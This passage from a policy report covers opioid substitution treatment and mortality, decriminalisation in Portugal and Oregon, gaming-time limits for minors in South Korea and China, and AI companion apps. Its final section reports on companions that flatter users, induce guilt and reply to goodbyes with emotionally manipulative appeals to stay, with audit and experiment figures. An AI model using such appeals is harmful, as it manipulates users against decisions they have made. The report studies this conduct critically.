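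The same policy can therefore protect people who haven't started and endanger those who have, and a single national average won't show this. The balance also changes with time. If the new OxyContin had arrived in 1996, few people would have been dependent on the old version, and there would have been much less demand for heroin to replace it. By 2010, hundreds of thousands of Americans were misusing OxyContin every month. Purdue replaced the old version within a week, and nobody had arranged extra treatment for the people who would look for another drug.

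## Opioid treatment, and decriminalisation in Portugal and Oregon

When reformulated OxyContin pushed some people towards heroin, doctors already had two effective drugs for treating opioid dependence, methadone and buprenorphine. Prescribing them is a form of harm reduction, and so is handing out clean needles. Removing criminal penalties for possession is a separate policy, though people often use the same term for it. A government can fund methadone clinics and still jail people for carrying heroin, as most American states do. It can also stop arresting people for possession before it has treatment available for them, which is roughly what Oregon did in 2021.

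### How methadone and buprenorphine work

Heroin wears off within hours, and a dependent person who doesn't take more goes into withdrawal. Methadone and buprenorphine act on the same receptors in the brain but last much longer, so one dose a day can prevent withdrawal and reduce craving without much of a high. Patients still depend on an opioid, but they know how strong it is and don't have to inject it or buy it from a dealer.

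A patient who takes a fixed dose each morning and then goes to work doesn't fit the medical definition of addiction well, which weakens some critics' objection that opioid treatment swaps one addiction for another.

Methadone is a full agonist, so its effect keeps growing with the dose, and too much can stop a person's breathing. Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, and its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises. This makes it safer than methadone, but it is less effective at keeping patients in treatment.

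### Deaths during and after treatment

Sordo, Barrio and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment*, combined 19 studies of about 123,000 people treated with methadone and 16,000 treated with buprenorphine. About 11 in every 1,000 people died per year while in methadone treatment, compared with 36 in every 1,000 after leaving it. For buprenorphine, the figures were about 4 and 10.

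The risk was especially high just after treatment stopped.

| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Methadone | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| First four weeks of treatment | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Rest of treatment | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| First four weeks after stopping | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Later | 13.5 | 10.9 |

These rates are lower than the overall methadone figures because they come from fewer studies and leave out a high-risk group of patients with HIV.

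At these rates, about 2.5 in every 1,000 people who leave methadone treatment die within four weeks, compared with about 0.4 in any four weeks of settled treatment. The most likely reason is that people lose their tolerance to opioids when their regular dose stops, so an amount of heroin they used to survive can kill them. Sordo and colleagues note similar peaks in deaths after people leave prison or hospital. A person who suddenly loses an AI companion may be very distressed, but doesn't face this particular danger.

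Methadone is risky early in treatment for a different reason. The body takes about 22 hours to clear half a dose, so the drug can build up over the first days faster than tolerance does.

A larger review, *Association of opioid agonist treatment with all-cause mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reached similar conclusions. According to The Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*, the review covered 15 randomised trials and 36 cohort studies with nearly 750,000 participants, and people in treatment died less than half as often as people out of it. Potts reports in a summary for Consultant360 that the death rate was six times higher in the four weeks after treatment ended than during treatment, and twice as high after that.

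These figures probably overstate what treatment does. Only 3,852 people took part in the randomised trials, so nearly all the evidence comes from patients who left treatment for their own reasons or were discharged by a clinic. Someone who relapses and stops attending was already in more danger before leaving. Santo and colleagues also found fewer deaths from cancer during treatment. Methadone doesn't treat cancer, so either regular contact with doctors helps or seriously ill people are more likely to drop out.

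However, when researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as how severe their drug use was, the gap in death rates stayed the same or grew. They mostly measured those differences at the start of treatment, so they could have missed a later crisis. Even so, a threefold difference in deaths is too large for selection to explain easily, and how treatment would prevent overdoses is well understood.

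The evidence on abrupt loss of treatment is less direct, because few of these patients lost it through a clinic closure or government budget cut. People who lose treatment that way may be more stable than the average person who drops out, but they have no time to reduce their dose gradually. A Norwegian study, *From restrictive to more liberal*, found no extra overdose deaths in the first weeks after treatment ended, so the peak in deaths may depend on how a programme handles patients who leave. A government that plans to close a service should still assume the first month will be dangerous.

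### Clean needles

Needle exchanges give people sterile needles and take back used ones, because sharing needles spreads HIV and hepatitis C. They don't require anyone to stop injecting. The evidence is strongest for HIV. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* cites a review that concluded that exchanges reduce HIV transmission safely and at a reasonable cost. Results for hepatitis C are mixed, and American exchanges seem to have had little effect on it.

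Needle exchanges can also bring people into contact with treatment. *All-cause mortality and overdose deaths among 4192 people who inject drugs* followed clients of Stockholm's needle exchange for ten years. Clients taking methadone or buprenorphine had about a 70% lower risk of death than those who weren't. Clients who had recently been through detoxification had a higher risk, as one would expect if lost tolerance is the problem.

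### Portugal's 2001 law

Portugal had one of Europe's worst heroin problems in the 1990s. *Portugal and It's Drugs Policy* (Vieira and Faria, 2022) puts the share of the population using heroin at 0.5% to 1%. In 1999, HIV was more common among people who injected drugs in Portugal than in any other EU country, according to *Overview of harm reduction in prisons in seven European countries*.

In 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of any drug for personal use as a crime, although it remained against the law. The authorities can treat anyone with more than about ten days' supply as a dealer. *Non-medical cannabis use* explains that police who find someone with less than that order them to appear before a "dissuasion commission" within 72 hours. These panels replaced the criminal courts for possession, and their members have backgrounds in fields such as law, health and social work. The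 panels assess whether the person has a drug problem and can refer them to treatment. They can't send anyone to prison, but they can impose other penalties, such as a ban on practising certain professions.

Portugal expanded services at the same time. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, notes that decriminalisation was one of 13 strategies in a national plan from 1999. The plan also included expanding harm reduction, improving healthcare for drug users, and doubling public investment in prevention and treatment over five years. Doctors had already been offering substitution treatment since 1977, pharmacies had exchanged needles since 1993, and a support network covered every district by 1997.

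Drug deaths and new HIV infections among people who inject drugs both fell in the years after the law. Spencer cites a 2017 study which concluded that the law had reduced drug-related deaths, but cautions that the study may have measured the effect of the whole plan rather than the law alone. Services seem a more likely explanation than the law for most of the fall in HIV because they supply clean needles, though removing penalties may make people less afraid to collect them. Portugal also started with the worst HIV rate in the EU, so some improvement was likely under almost any policy.

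Portugal's economic crisis led to serious cuts in public health spending. Overdose deaths later rose again, although they remain low by European standards, and residents of Lisbon and Porto have complained of more drug use in the streets. Possession has stayed decriminalised throughout, so decriminalisation alone can't explain both the earlier improvement and the later setback. Weaker services could explain the setback, but so could changes in which drugs people take.

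### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon's voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020, and it took effect on 1 February 2021. Possessing a small amount of any drug became a violation with a maximum fine of $100, which people could avoid by completing a health assessment within 45 days, as Joshi, Rivera and colleagues explain in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose*. Selling drugs remained a crime.

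The measure was also supposed to provide about $300 million every two years from cannabis taxes for treatment and other services. Oregon needed the money, because it ranked last among the states for access to drug and alcohol treatment in 2020. But Spencer reports that the state had paid out only $40 million by June 2022, when it was already spending about $236 million a year on prevention and treatment. As of April that year, the new money had not paid for any extra treatment beds. Most of it went out in spring 2022 or later, more than a year after the penalties ended. Few people called the hotline that offered health assessments.

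Public drug use in Portland and a sharp rise in overdose deaths turned many people against the measure. In 2024 (in April, according to Brown University, 2025), legislators made possession a misdemeanour again, punishable by up to six months in jail. The new penalties took effect on 1 September. The new law also set up a system for referring people to treatment, according to Portland State University's *PSU Researchers Release Final Report in Landmark Project*.

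The return of penalties can't have started the recent fall in deaths. The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for decriminalisation, reports in *The Truth about Overdose and Drug Decriminalization in Oregon* (2026) that overdose deaths in the state fell from 1,900 in 2023 to 1,480 in 2024, and that the steep decline began in March, six months before the penalties came back. It gives Measure 110's services part of the credit, but deaths were falling across the United States by then, including in states that had never changed their laws.

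### Did Measure 110 cost lives?

Spencer found that Measure 110 increased overdose deaths. *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026) also found an increase. Joshi and colleagues found no significant effect. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) and *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA* (Gilmour, Dhungel and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant effect.

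| Study | Period after the law | Adjusts for fentanyl? | Estimated effect on deaths in Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | To December 2021 | No | 181 more |
| Joshi and colleagues | To March 2022 | No | About 160 more, not statistically significant |
| Zoorob and colleagues | To December 2022 | Yes | Between 289 fewer and 117 more |
| Hall and colleagues | To December 2023 | Not in this figure | 1,186 more |
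| Gilmour and colleagues | To 2023 | Only by comparing neighbouring states | No significant difference |

Spencer and Joshi's team used almost the same method. Each built a "synthetic Oregon", a weighted mix of other states whose overdose deaths closely tracked Oregon's before the law. The estimated effect is the gap in overdose deaths between the real and synthetic Oregon after February 2021.

The studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Joshi and colleagues estimated 0.268 extra deaths a month per 100,000 people, or about 160 deaths over 14 months in a state of 4.2 million. The studies differ mainly in how unusual that increase looks. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other states as if it had changed its law. In Spencer's analysis, Oregon stood out more than any other state. In Joshi and colleagues' analysis, 12 of the 49 comparison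 areas stood out more than Oregon, so the increase could easily be chance, but this falls far short of showing that the law had no effect.

### Fentanyl arrived at the same time

Fentanyl spread across the United States from east to west. Zoorob and colleagues tracked it through forensic laboratory tests of drugs seized by police. They date its rapid spread to 2014 in New England but to the first half of 2021 in Oregon, just as Measure 110 took effect. This is a serious problem for a synthetic Oregon built from states that fentanyl reached earlier. Deaths in those states might level off while Oregon's rose sharply, and researchers would then mistake fentanyl's effect for the law's.

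Without any adjustment, Zoorob and colleagues also found that deaths in Oregon rose well above the expected level. The excess disappeared when they added fentanyl's share of all drug seizures to their model. When they made the same adjustment to one of Spencer's models, the estimate fell from 0.25 extra deaths a month per 100,000 people to 0.09. The adjusted result is compatible with no effect, but also with the full effect that Spencer reported, because its margin of error runs up to 0.31.

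Hall and colleagues object that the law itself may have changed fentanyl's share of seizures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories test 1,000 samples a year and 100 contain fentanyl. If police then stop arresting people for possession and send in 500 fewer samples of other drugs, fentanyl's share doubles from 10% to 20%, although there is no more of it on the streets. Researchers who adjust for this share would attribute to fentanyl deaths that the law might have caused.

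City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece strongly against decriminalisation, describes how Hall and colleagues still found that deaths rose after decriminalisation when they used fentanyl reports per person or fentanyl's share of opioid reports. The per-person measure has the opposite flaw. If police make fewer arrests, they probably find less fentanyl too, so the measure would understate its spread and make the law look worse. The share of opioid reports seems the best of the three, because fewer arrests should reduce reports of both heroin and fentanyl.

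The estimate of 1,186 extra deaths is probably too high, though, because it comes from the comparison with a synthetic Oregon before any adjustment for fentanyl. Some of the evidence from neighbouring Washington also casts doubt on whether decriminalisation caused the deaths. Washington's supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law in February 2021, but legislators made possession a misdemeanour within months. Hall and colleagues still estimate 1,895 extra deaths there by the end of 2023, an increase of 30%, compared with 38% in Oregon. If a few months without penalties had nearly the same effect as three years, perhaps the cause was a lasting fall in arrests and not the law itself. Or something else, most likely fentanyl, may have been killing people in both states.

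Gilmour and colleagues estimate that opioid deaths in Oregon turned upwards in December 2019, more than a year before Measure 110 took effect in February 2021, and that all but one of the neighbouring states had a similar upturn before that date. Measure 110 is therefore very unlikely to have started the rise, but it could still have added to it. The comparison with neighbouring states also has a weakness. According to Webster, in *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"*, those states included Washington, where possession was also decriminalised, so if decriminalisation did increase deaths, some of the increase would have appeared in the comparison group as well as in Oregon.

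Fentanyl probably caused most of the increase in Oregon's overdose deaths, because deaths rose steeply in state after state as it arrived, regardless of their possession laws. It is still unclear whether Measure 110 also contributed. A modest increase is plausible, since fewer arrests may have put less pressure on people to enter treatment. But with fewer people in jail, fewer should have come out with lowered tolerance, and people who are less afraid of arrest may be more willing to call an ambulance. The measure's supporters had hoped it would reduce deaths, but none of the five studies found a significant reduction.

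### Separating the law from the services

Two cases can't establish that decriminalisation works if a government also pays for treatment, though this popular explanation for the difference between Portugal and Oregon may well be true. Portugal changed its law and expanded its services at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Oregon changed its law first, which should make the law's effect easier to see, but that effect is hard to separate from those of fentanyl and the pandemic. The two places also differed in how hard they pushed people towards help. Portugal summons people to a panel within three days, while in Oregon the only pressure was a $100 fine.

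Prompt funding might not have been enough to prevent the deaths that Spencer attributes to the measure. Sordo and colleagues found about 10 fewer overdose deaths a year for every 1,000 people in methadone treatment. At that rate, Oregon would have needed nearly 20,000 more people in treatment throughout 2021 to prevent 181 deaths in 11 months. The number could be much smaller now that fentanyl makes being out of treatment more dangerous, but treatment would still have to expand greatly in a state with too few clinics.

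National or state trends are a poor way to judge services. *Cohort Profile* reports that in Scotland the death rate among people in treatment was 70% lower than among those out of it, yet drug deaths among people who had received treatment more than tripled between 2011–12 and 2019–20. Deaths rose both in and out of treatment, so anyone looking only at the total might have concluded that treatment didn't work.

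Oregon may now offer a better test. The state restored penalties in September 2024 but has kept funding the services, the reverse of what happened in 2021. Fentanyl had spread throughout the state before penalties returned, so its arrival can't distort the comparison again. Researchers could compare deaths in counties that quickly resumed arrests with deaths in counties that send most people to treatment, provided that deaths in the two groups had followed parallel trends beforehand.

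## Limits on minors' gaming time in China and South Korea

Most mandatory gambling limits cap money. South Korea and China instead capped minors' time on online games by requiring companies to lock them out at certain hours. These rules are the closest precedent for a legal limit on how long someone may use a digital product.

### South Korea's midnight ban

From 20 November 2011, South Korean law required games companies to keep under-16s out of online computer games between midnight and 6 am. The government wanted children to sleep more and was worried about game addiction. Companies that broke the law faced a fine of up to 10 million won (about $8,560) or up to two years in prison, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korea plans to abolish gaming curfew*.

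South Korea's ban restricted the hours when children could play but did not limit their total playing time. A 14-year-old could legally play from the end of school until midnight, and phone games were exempt.

Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction*, used a national survey to compare about 142,000 students aged 15 or under with 102,000 older ones. In 2012 the younger group's internet use fell by 3.6 minutes a day relative to the older group's. By 2014 the difference was no longer significant, and the shutdown policy had no effect on sleep or internet addiction in any year.

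An average change this small could result from a large change among a few children. If 6% of children had each given up an hour of gaming after midnight, the average would have fallen by 3.6 minutes. But those children would probably also have slept longer, and the survey shows no sign of longer sleep.

*Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017) analysed the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the same survey and did find a gain in sleep, of 1.5 minutes. It also estimated that the ban reduced the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points but raised the probability of heavy internet use by 1.6 points. With samples this large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

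Both studies looked at internet use as a whole. A Korean study of gaming time specifically, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown*, found that neither the ban nor a separate system that let families choose the hours when a game would be blocked had any effect on gaming time. Evasion may be one reason. Hwang and Park (2016), in *Exploring the Causal Structure of Adolescent Media Addiction and Policy Intervention*, cite an estimate that 40% of adolescent players accessed games illegally, for example by using a parent's registration number.

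South Korea's government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the ban. *Korea to lift game curfew for children* (Bahk, 2021) reports that ministries said many children now played on phones, and that children mostly used the internet for videos and social media. The ministries also said the ban could infringe children's right to make their own decisions. Public anger had grown after Microsoft said it would apply the ban to *Minecraft* players under 16, according to *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022* (Han, 2021). The ban ended on 1 January 2022, leaving only the system that families control.

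Phones also eroded the benefits of Norway's slot machine ban, but only after the ban had clearly reduced gambling. South Korea's limit on minors' gaming time had very little effect even in its first year. In Japan, Kagawa Prefecture restricted adolescents' gaming time in 2020, and its government reported only a slight decline in signs of gaming dependence (Kobayashi, Sasaki and Shimizu, *Gaming disorder prevention among adolescents in Japan*, 2026).

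### China's limits of 2019 and 2021

China's rules were much stricter. From 1 November 2019, companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and lock them out from 10 pm to 8 am.

On 30 August 2021, five days after South Korea announced its repeal, China restricted minors' gaming to between 8 pm and 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021). This cut the legal maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three.

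Players have to register with their real identity, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. Some companies also scan players' faces at login or during play to check that the person playing is the adult who owns the account. The limits don't apply to offline games.

### Seven billion hours of play

The best-known evaluation of the 2019 rule found no sign that it worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analyzed records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play them. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China over 22 weeks, 11 before the rule took effect and 11 after.

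The researchers defined heavy gaming as at least four hours a day on at least six days a week. They said in advance that they would treat a change as meaningful only if the odds of heavy gaming at least doubled or halved. They later ran the same comparison for the 2021 rule at the suggestion of the paper's reviewers.

| | Before 2019 rule | After | Before 2021 rule | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
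| Player profiles gaming heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average play per profile per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Heavy gaming rose slightly after both rules. Zendle and colleagues don't think the 2019 rule caused the rise, because heavy gaming rose more over the same weeks in several other countries, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. They also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks and again found no reduction.

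The main weakness is that the data did not include players' ages. The rule applied only to minors, and most players were adults. At Tencent, China's largest games company, minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in September 2020. If they also made up 6.4% of the heavy gamers in Unity's data, stopping every one of them would have reduced heavy gaming from 0.77% to 0.72%. The test required a fall of about half, so even a perfectly effective rule would have failed it unless minors made up about half of all heavy gamers.

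Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could have played more while minors played less, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. *Zendle et al. (2023) cannot support its claims due to a flawed design*, a rebuttal accepted by *Collabra: Psychology*, argues that the study could not have measured the effect on minors even in principle, and calls for a formal expression of concern. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the study, had rejected the rebuttal. The critics' main point is right. The study is good evidence that the rule did not transform gaming in China as a whole, but it provides almost no evidence about children.

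The Unity data have two other limitations. They don't link a person's profiles in different games, so someone who plays two games for two and a half hours a day each looks like two moderate players. They also come mostly from small developers, which may be less likely to obey the rule than Tencent. If minors left Tencent's games for smaller ones, these records would show more play even if children were playing less overall.

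### Surveys after the 2021 rule

Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time and spending was lower in September 2021 than a year earlier. Surveys of young people also point to a fall, and they have the advantage of recording who is a minor.

The most useful evidence comes from *Restricting Video Games in China*, a working paper by Wang that uses a national household survey from 2020 and 2022. The paper compares high-school students aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19, who could play as much as they liked. Relative to the older students, the share of minors who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58%, and minors' total internet use fell by 56 minutes a day, or about a fifth.

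That second figure is surprisingly large. Wang calculates that a typical high-school student who went from the usual amount of gaming to the new legal maximum would play about 48 minutes less a day. Internet use fell by more than that, even though some students were certainly breaking the rule. Some may have cut down on other online activities too. But students may also have become less willing to admit to gaming once most of it was banned, and people are poor at estimating their screen time. Both surveys took place during the pandemic, which could have affected school-leavers differently from younger students. When Wang included teenagers who were not in high school, the fall in gaming was small and not statistically significant.

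Younger children also report playing less. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 young people averaging just under 11 years old. The children said they had played for 60 minutes a day before the 2021 rule and 44 minutes after it, and 93.6% said they complied. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, above the legal maximum of three. Some of that may have been offline play, which the rule allows, or children may have been breaking the rule without saying so.

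This survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the gaming limit from the effects of the government's restrictions on homework and private tutoring, also introduced in 2021. *The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour* followed 7,054 pupils through all these changes, so it can't isolate the effect of the gaming limit either.

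Less gaming did not lead to any clear benefits. Wang found no improvement in study time, exercise, grades or health, and students slept about three minutes less. The survey included fewer than 1,000 people of this age in each round, so it could have missed modest improvements. Wang also found no robust effect on the exam results of 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou five months after the rule took effect, though that is a short time for grades to change. Still, the government justified the limit on health grounds, and a policy that takes away something children enjoy needs to benefit them in ways beyond reducing their hours of gaming.

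### Borrowed accounts

The simplest way to get around the limit is to play on an adult's account. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 430 young people who had previously played for at least two hours a day. Three months after the 2021 rule took effect, 14% said they were using a relative's identity and 3% said they were renting an account. Rule-breaking was more common in rural areas (21%) than in cities (11%).

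These are probably underestimates, because the researchers recruited pupils through their teachers, and children may not want their teachers to know they broke a national rule. Wang cites reports from parents and students in which about a third of minors used a parent's account.

The survey also casts doubt on the 2019 rule. All 430 young people had been playing for more than the 90 minutes a day it allowed, and they averaged three and a half hours. Offline games might explain some of this, but the 2019 limit probably wasn't restraining them much. This is better evidence against that rule than the Unity data, even though the sample is much smaller.

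By 2025, China's games industry was openly describing parents as the weak point. *游戏防沉迷进入"家庭攻坚"阶段*, in the magazine Banyuetan (2025), summarises an industry report in which 71% of minors played for no more than three hours a week. Of those who played longer, more than 70% had used the account or identity of a parent or older relative. These figures imply that about a fifth of minors were getting past the limit this way. Many had help, since 45% of parents said they would use their own identity card to register a child.

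Banyuetan presents the 71% as proof that the limits work. But Wang cites industry figures showing that 68% of minors played less than three hours a week before the 2021 rule and 75% did after it. If these surveys are comparable, about two-thirds of minors were already within the new limit, and more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by 2025. The share also doesn't reflect any reduction among children who still play more than three hours, such as one who went from 20 hours a week to six.

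Tencent now lets parents limit a single session on their own account or trigger a face scan if they suspect a child is using it. These tools help parents who want to enforce the limit, but not when the parents themselves handed over the account. Any rule that relies on a registered age has this weakness, which could also affect protections for minors in China's 2026 rules on AI companions.

### The move to short videos

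When Zhou and colleagues asked the 430 heavy gamers what they did when they wanted to play but couldn't, 59% said they watched short videos. That was the most common answer, ahead of listening to music (45%) and playing sport (36%). For the children who watched videos, the rule may have replaced a game with a recommendation feed. The researchers classed watching short videos as an undesirable alternative.

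Wang, however, found no significant change in the share of students who watched short videos or who did so daily. These findings are compatible because many of the heavy gamers probably watched videos already, and the question did not ask whether they watched more than before. Wang also could not see whether students who already watched every day were watching for longer. But if total internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, videos can have replaced only part of the lost gaming time.

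Banyuetan reports that games now take up less than 20% of minors' online entertainment time in China, as minors turn to video and social media. China's limit may have contributed to this shift, but South Korean ministries described the same shift in their country, where children could play freely until midnight.

### Separating recorded play from real play

A company's records show the age of the account holder, who may not be the player. In a hypothetical example, minors play a company's games for 6 million hours a month, all on their own accounts. After a new limit, they play 1 million hours on their own accounts and 3 million on their parents' accounts. Recorded play by minors falls by 83%, but their actual play falls by 33%.

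China's 2021 rule probably reduced minors' gaming, because Tencent's records and surveys of people whose ages were known both show a decline. But the decline was almost certainly smaller than Tencent's records show.

Better use of companies' data could reduce the uncertainty. If children were borrowing accounts, play on accounts registered to people in their sixties should have jumped in September 2021, especially after school and at weekends. Companies could also run face scans on a random sample of adult accounts and publish the failure rate. However, a grandparent who lends a child an account may be just as willing to take the face scan.

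Another way to test whether the limit reduces play is to compare a household's total playing time before and after a child turns eighteen, when the limit ends. The total should rise if the limit had been holding the child back. If the child had been using a parent's account all along, play would move to the child's own account and the total would barely change.

None of these methods would detect children switching to another company's games or to videos. To detect that, researchers would need families who agree to have them record who uses each phone and computer in the home, and for what. Such families may be more careful about screen time than most, but their records would show what children did with the time they no longer spent on games.

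## How AI companions hold users, and what happened when they were withdrawn

Most companies that run AI companions earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they usually gain when people stay longer and return more often. Their apps use daily rewards and levels borrowed from video games and, unlike slot machines, can also make users feel guilty for leaving. It is harder to establish whether these techniques lead to compulsive use, or what happens to users when a company takes a companion away.

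### The main techniques

An app with a memory stores details from earlier conversations and gives them to the model, so a companion's replies can mention yesterday's job interview. Anyone who moves to a rival app has to start again without that history. But memory may have little effect on attachment, at least over a few weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which some participants, chosen at random, used a chatbot with access to their past conversations. They clearly noticed the difference, but it had little effect on how attached they became. Memory could still matter more over years of use.

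Chatbots can end up flattering users without anyone planning it, because developers train models on people's ratings of chatbot replies, and people tend to like agreement and praise. Kirk and colleagues point out that these ratings usually come from single conversations, where a warm, friendly chatbot is most appealing.

Companions also produce messages about their supposed feelings and needs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion, and one who worried about what would happen to their Replika if they could no longer talk to it. Companies sometimes encourage these feelings. Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues,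 2026).

### Five apps examined in Dublin

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for such techniques in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin followed the same script in each app, first as a new user, then while exploring the free features, and finally as a subscriber. Two researchers then separately marked the "dark patterns" in recordings of these sessions, defined as designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

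The researchers found 276 cases, a figure that *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (Pandit, Rauh and colleagues, July 2026) made a headline finding. It includes 87 cases of unclear, missing or misleading information and 100 of skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny cross. The other 89 went into a catch-all category, where the researchers disagreed most often. The total is a poor measure of how strongly these apps hold users, because many of the cases are ways of selling subscriptions rather than holding attention, and a confusing price counts as much as a message begging the user to stay.

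All five apps nudged users to come back regularly, for example with notifications or messages expressing worry about their absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency on their first visit each day. These three also scored the "relationship" in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". Linky and Paradot gave users the same currency for turning on notifications. Linky also had slot machine games and random card draws, which are very similar to loot boxes. In Paradot, users who tried to read the companion's "memories" of their conversations were prompted to pay for an upgrade.

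The researcher also told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Nomi was responding to a single message from a new user, so the reply doesn't show how often companions respond that way.

### Appeals to users who say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

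| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied the companion would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

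Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, shows that companies can avoid such replies. But the audit doesn't show that the other companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and users had probably written many of them. A character written to be possessive will tend to object to a goodbye even if the company never asked for that.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each participant received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

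| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

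The researchers describe this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective reply kept people only 82 seconds longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained part of that reply's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after manipulative replies, but enjoyment didn't explain either. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

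Manipulative replies to goodbyes probably add little to total use. De Freitas and colleagues looked at three sets of real conversations with chatbots and found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. A company would gain about four seconds per conversation if 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, 37% of goodbyes got a manipulative reply, and each of those replies kept the user for an extra 44 seconds, the average across the five types. The gain would be larger for people who have long conversations, since they say goodbye more often. But people who spend hours a day with a companion are probably staying for other reasons.

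A ban on these replies could still be worthwhile, because they work against a decision the user has already made. Competition is unlikely to get rid of them all. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies. Those who read the arm-grabbing message or the claim to need the user were much more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral reply. The reply that hinted at one more thing to say, which had kept people the longest, did not make readers more inclined to quit.

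### Trials of chatbot use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial involving a major AI company. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

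Its best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But this is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The researchers' adjustment for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it can't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might well become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

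The effects in the randomised comparisons were small and rather surprising. The expressive voice led to slightly less emotional dependence than text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Personal topics led to slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic, but slightly more loneliness.

The researchers adjusted these comparisons for daily use, but the expressive voice had itself raised daily use, to 6.2 minutes from 4.4 with text. If a design does harm by making people talk for longer, comparing people who talked for the same time will hide that harm. Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the time of year.

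Kirk and colleagues' trial gives better evidence about design because it varied how warmly the chatbot behaved. The team adjusted an AI model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they rated the warmer versions only 4 points more engaging than the colder ones by the twentieth session, down from 11 points in the first, as the novelty wore off. The trial found a mild version of the split that addiction researchers describe between "wanting" something and "liking" it. In serious addictions, people want a drug intensely even when they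 no longer enjoy it much.

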